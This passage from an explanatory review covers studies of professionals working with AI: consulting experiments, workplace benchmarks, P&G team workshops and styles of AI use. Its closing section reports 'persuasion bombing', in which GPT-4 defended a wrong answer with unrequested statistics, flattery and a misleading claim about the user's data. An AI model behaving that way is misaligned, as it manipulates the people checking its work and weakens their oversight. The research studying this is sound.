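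The two sets of tasks are also hard to compare directly, because the researchers measured correctness only on the Kleding case. Tasks like writing a shoe slogan have no right answer. GPT-4 improved the writing in both sets, and only correctness fell. The researchers reply that consulting firms do judge the two kinds of work differently. Still, the experiment may show a difference between good writing and correct answers as much as a difference between two kinds of task.

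Some of the other objections are weaker. Because the preregistration has gaps, readers must take the researchers' word that they classed the case as outside the frontier beforehand. This is easy to believe, since they kept redrafting the case until GPT-4 failed. BCG's role might also look suspicious, since it collected the data and employed three of the authors, and a fourth, Karim Lakhani, advised it on AI strategy. But a firm that wanted to promote AI had little reason to publish a result in which its own staff did worse when they used it.

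The participants were early in their careers, and about half had been at BCG for a year or less. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that more experienced managers might respond differently. The newer consultants were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the case than their longer-serving colleagues, after adjusting for which group they were in. More senior people might therefore do better on it, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 would mislead them less.

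The experiment's biggest gap is that it had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone. We therefore can't tell whether the consultants added anything to its answers on the shoe questions, or exactly how often it got the case wrong.

### How far the frontier has moved since GPT-4

Most later tests have the opposite gap, measuring AI alone and leaving out people working with it. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from an accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37% without AI, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, had scored close to zero.

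*GDPval*, a much broader test by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), shows the same trend. It uses tasks drawn from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. An expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, according to Epoch AI. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that in the first results, from 2025, GPT-4o matched or beat the professional 12.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 47.6% of the time. The article calls these win rates, although they include ties. In the updated results, the top model reached about 74%.

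According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% of comparisons that involved Excel files but only 14% of those in plain text. More recent rankings, such as Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, compare models with each other, so they can't show where people still do better.

Consulting itself appears in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, one of which sets multi-hour tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. The best listed model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%. On harder material the models still fail most of the time:

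- The best model scores only 12% on the test that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, designed around fields such as chip design, law and finance.
- On GDP.xlsx, a test by the data company Surge AI that requires models to follow evidence across a workbook, the leader is Gemini 4 Argon with 38.3%. This is probably the closest of these tests to the Kleding spreadsheet.

A task with a low score can still be inside the frontier, since people working alone might do even worse. Unaided professionals may score lower than one would expect, as Barton's accountants did.

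Models still make the kind of error that misled the consultants. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a homeowner who asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that she would qualify for a large tax exemption on either date, but it did not mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale were delayed past August 2027. As with Kleding, the analysis was correct in what it covered but left out an important fact, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the omission.

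Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 design with a newer model. BCG ran another large experiment in 2024, with 480 consultants, but Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, tested whether AI lets people do work they lack the skills for, such as writing code to clean data. A current model would probably solve the Kleding case, which took unaided consultants only 38 minutes. Anyone repeating the experiment would then need a new case that consultants usually get right and the model usually gets wrong, and the researchers already had difficulty finding one for GPT-4.

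## Experiments on teams and records of how professionals use AI

The recruiters and consultants worked alone, but Dell'Acqua has also run two experiments on teams, with results that seem to conflict. At Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, people with AI wrote better proposals than people without it. In a video game, teams did worse when an AI replaced a human player. He and his colleagues have also studied the consultants' chat records to find out how GPT-4 led so many of them to the wrong answer.

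### Can AI stand in for a colleague?

For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 P&G professionals spent a day in an online workshop in mid-2024. (The 2025 working paper counted only the 776 who also completed the surveys.) They had to propose a new product, package or marketing idea for a real problem in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert raters scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

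The table compares each group with people working alone without AI. Quality and emotions are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results are spread.

| Group | Quality | Time spent | Proposals in the top tenth | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | – | – | 5.8% | – | – |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | about the same | 9.5% | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
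| One person with AI | +0.37 | −16.4% | 7.7% | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | −12.7% | 15.0% | +0.64 | −0.24 |

AI raised the average score of people working alone by about 10%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen proposal written with AI would beat one written without it about 60% of the time. The corresponding figure for the consultants' shoe questions was over 90%. Part of the difference arises because each consultant's score averaged up to 18 answers, which reduces the effect of luck, while each P&G score depended on a single proposal. P&G's staff also knew their problems well, so AI may have had less to add.

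The best-known finding is that individuals with AI matched pairs without it. The individuals scored slightly higher, but the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about 0.1 standard deviations to an advantage of about 0.35. Even a small disadvantage might be worthwhile for the firm, because a pair takes up two people's time. The times in the table come from the 2025 version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*; the main text of the 2026 article omits them. They imply that one person with AI used well under half the working hours of a pair, not counting the hour of training that the AI groups got first.

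AI helped pairs less than it helped lone workers. It raised pairs' scores by 0.15 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that about 60% of AI's benefit to a lone worker comes from supplying what a colleague otherwise would, though they call this estimate only indicative. Even "indicative" may be too strong, because chance alone would produce a gap this large between the gains for lone workers and pairs about one time in six. Pairs with AI wrote the most proposals in the top tenth, so a firm looking for one outstanding idea might still want two people on the job, though the pairs' lead over lone workers with AI fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

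Proposals written with AI were roughly 900 words long, compared with 380 for those written without it, so the raters may have been rewarding presentation. The researchers reply that longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, but probably few of those people wrote anything close to 900 words. A better reply is that AI had already improved the five initial ideas that each person or pair listed before choosing one to develop.

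AI seemed to make people worse at only one step, choosing among those ideas. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The researchers suspect that the chatbot gave flattering feedback or that people put in less effort, but they note that participants may not have consulted the AI about the choice at all.

AI also narrowed the gap between professions. Among people working alone without it, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. The researchers conclude that AI can give people access to expertise they lack. There is less evidence that it made up for inexperience. The researchers describe employees who rarely develop products as doing relatively poorly on their own, but without AI these employees scored almost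 the same as those who develop them regularly (−0.01 against 0.01 standard deviations). AI helped the experienced group slightly more.

People with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task, and less anxiety, frustration and distress. Participants had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who got to use it may simply have been pleased to have the chance. They were nine percentage points less likely than the control group to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, so their better mood did not make them overconfident. The researchers add that some friction can be useful in creative work, so enjoying the work more does not necessarily make people more productive in the long run.

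Most pairs were strangers who worked together online for a day, so the experiment cannot show how AI affects a lasting team whose members know each other's strengths and have to deal with the consequences of each other's decisions. The researchers did not observe whether P&G developed the ideas or whether customers bought the resulting products. They argue that even a slightly better chance of a hit could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the raters could only guess at that chance. The workshop's problems were also open-ended, so unlike the Kleding case, they had no single right answer for the AI to miss.

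### An AI player in a video game

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, found nearly the opposite. They set up small "laboratory firms", teams that had to coordinate in a Nintendo Switch game, and randomly introduced automated players and new human recruits. The automated agent was better at the game than people, yet teams performed worse and had more coordination failures when it replaced a human player. Trust within the teams fell, and human players put in less effort. The damage was greatest in the short term and in teams of low or medium skill.

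The most likely reason for the difference is that the two AIs had different jobs. The game agent took over a player's role and acted by itself, so its human teammates had to adjust their moves to it in real time. P&G's chatbot responded only to requests, and its users could ignore suggestions they disliked or tell it in plain English what to change, which is presumably harder with a game character. Also, a few bad suggestions won't necessarily ruin a proposal, whereas one badly timed move can immediately lose a team points. But the experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

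Kogut told Columbia Business School that firms need to ask whether AI and people can work effectively as a team, as well as whether AI will replace workers. More recent evidence suggests that an AI's own skill poorly predicts how much it will help. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on how well they did seven work tasks alone and how well they guided a worker through them. On five tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best guide. On three, the worker did better without help than with help from any model. This supports Dell'Acqua's advice to judge an AI by how well it and a person perform together.

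### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

These experiments measured results, which show little about what people did with the AI. Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School led two studies, both co-authored by Dell'Acqua, that tried to find out from the chat records of consultants who had access to GPT-4 for the Kleding case.

One of them, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), sorted 244 consultants by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it. Four of its co-authors describe the results in a magazine article, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*:

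- **Centaurs** (14%) made both decisions themselves and used GPT-4 for particular jobs. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.
- **Cyborgs** (60%) decided what to do but let GPT-4 largely shape how. They went back and forth with it throughout the task, breaking the problem into parts and questioning its answers.
- **Self-automators** (27%) left both decisions to GPT-4. They typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts, and 44% of them accepted the result without changing anything, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*.

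Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. Candelon and colleagues therefore recommend that firms encourage people to work like centaurs when accuracy matters most.

The records do not show that adopting the centaur style would improve accuracy. The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, but the consultants chose how to use it. Good analysts may have preferred to do their own analysis, and their skill may explain why they got the case right. There were also only about 34 centaurs. GPT-4 tended to get this case wrong, so one would expect the people who relied on it least to do best. The ranking might have been different on the shoe questions, where GPT-4's answers were good. To test whether the centaur style itself improves accuracy, researchers would have to assign it at random, for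 example by telling half the participants to finish their own analysis before opening the chat.

Candelon and colleagues also conclude that centaurs deepened their professional expertise, cyborgs learned how to work with AI while keeping the expertise they had, and self-automators gained neither. The evidence for this is thin, because consultants with GPT-4 spent only about half an hour on the case, and some of what is known about their learning comes from follow-up interviews, according to Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*. Someone who asks for the formula for compound growth may well learn it, but showing that one style builds expertise and another erodes it would require testing people's skills before and after months of work.

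The proportions may not hold elsewhere either. The researchers told Walsh that self-automators may be more common in ordinary offices, because these consultants were highly motivated and knew researchers were watching them. The educational technology newsletter On EdTech (2026) finds the types useful but points out that they are not rigid and that the sample is narrow.

A manager could not identify the types from finished work alone. In the P&G experiment, participants whose proposals were entirely AI-written used about 24 prompts on average, while those who kept at least some AI text averaged about 19, according to the working paper. So people who copied everything had not necessarily left the thinking to the AI, and some may have spent a long time getting the text they wanted.

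### When GPT-4 defended its mistakes

Randazzo's other study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), is about consultants who did question the AI. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how 72 of them tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by asking for clarification, demanding reasons or pointing out problems. GPT-4 often defended its answer instead of correcting it. Its first replies added many statistics in favour of the original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, the replies became apologetic and flattering but kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, GPT-4 used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. One reply apologised for "the confusion" and then suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

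The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to the abstract of their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm people into abandoning their own judgement.

This cause of error differs from reduced effort, because these consultants were already checking GPT-4's output. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 model, effort always reveals the truth, but these consultants spent their effort questioning GPT-4, which produced more arguments for its wrong answer. Paying them to try harder might only have made the conversation longer. Rereading the interviews would have helped more, because they contained the clue that GPT-4 had missed.

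The researchers therefore recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking the AI for neutral answers. They also suggest that firms use a second AI to criticise the first, though the second might miss the same clue.

Both causes probably contributed to the consultants' errors. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the study's sample as 244, which suggests that only about three in ten consultants challenged GPT-4 in this way. Its replies to challenges can't explain the mistakes of consultants who never challenged it.

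The records show that GPT-4 often responded this way and in what order, which comparing average scores could not have revealed. But they can't show how many mistakes the replies caused among the consultants who challenged it. Those consultants may have differed from the rest, and some might have chosen the wrong brand even if GPT-4 had answered neutrally. A proper test would give everyone the same wrong recommendation and randomly vary how the AI responded to objections.

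Hila Lifshitz, a co-author, nevertheless told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", referring to the practice of relying on people to supervise AI. One task and one model are far too little evidence for that claim, especially as most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand.

The education blogger Downes (2026) objects that the study used a model from 2023, and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The second objection is weak, since most consultants without AI found the intended answer. The first is more serious because newer models may change their answers more readily when someone objects, or they may produce more persuasive arguments for their mistakes, and the study can't show which.

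Downes also says that a business student might defend an answer in the same way, and that need not be a fault. If GPT-4 had been right, the same persistence would have kept people from abandoning a good answer. An AI that changed its answer after every objection would not have helped the recruiters, who already overruled good advice too often.
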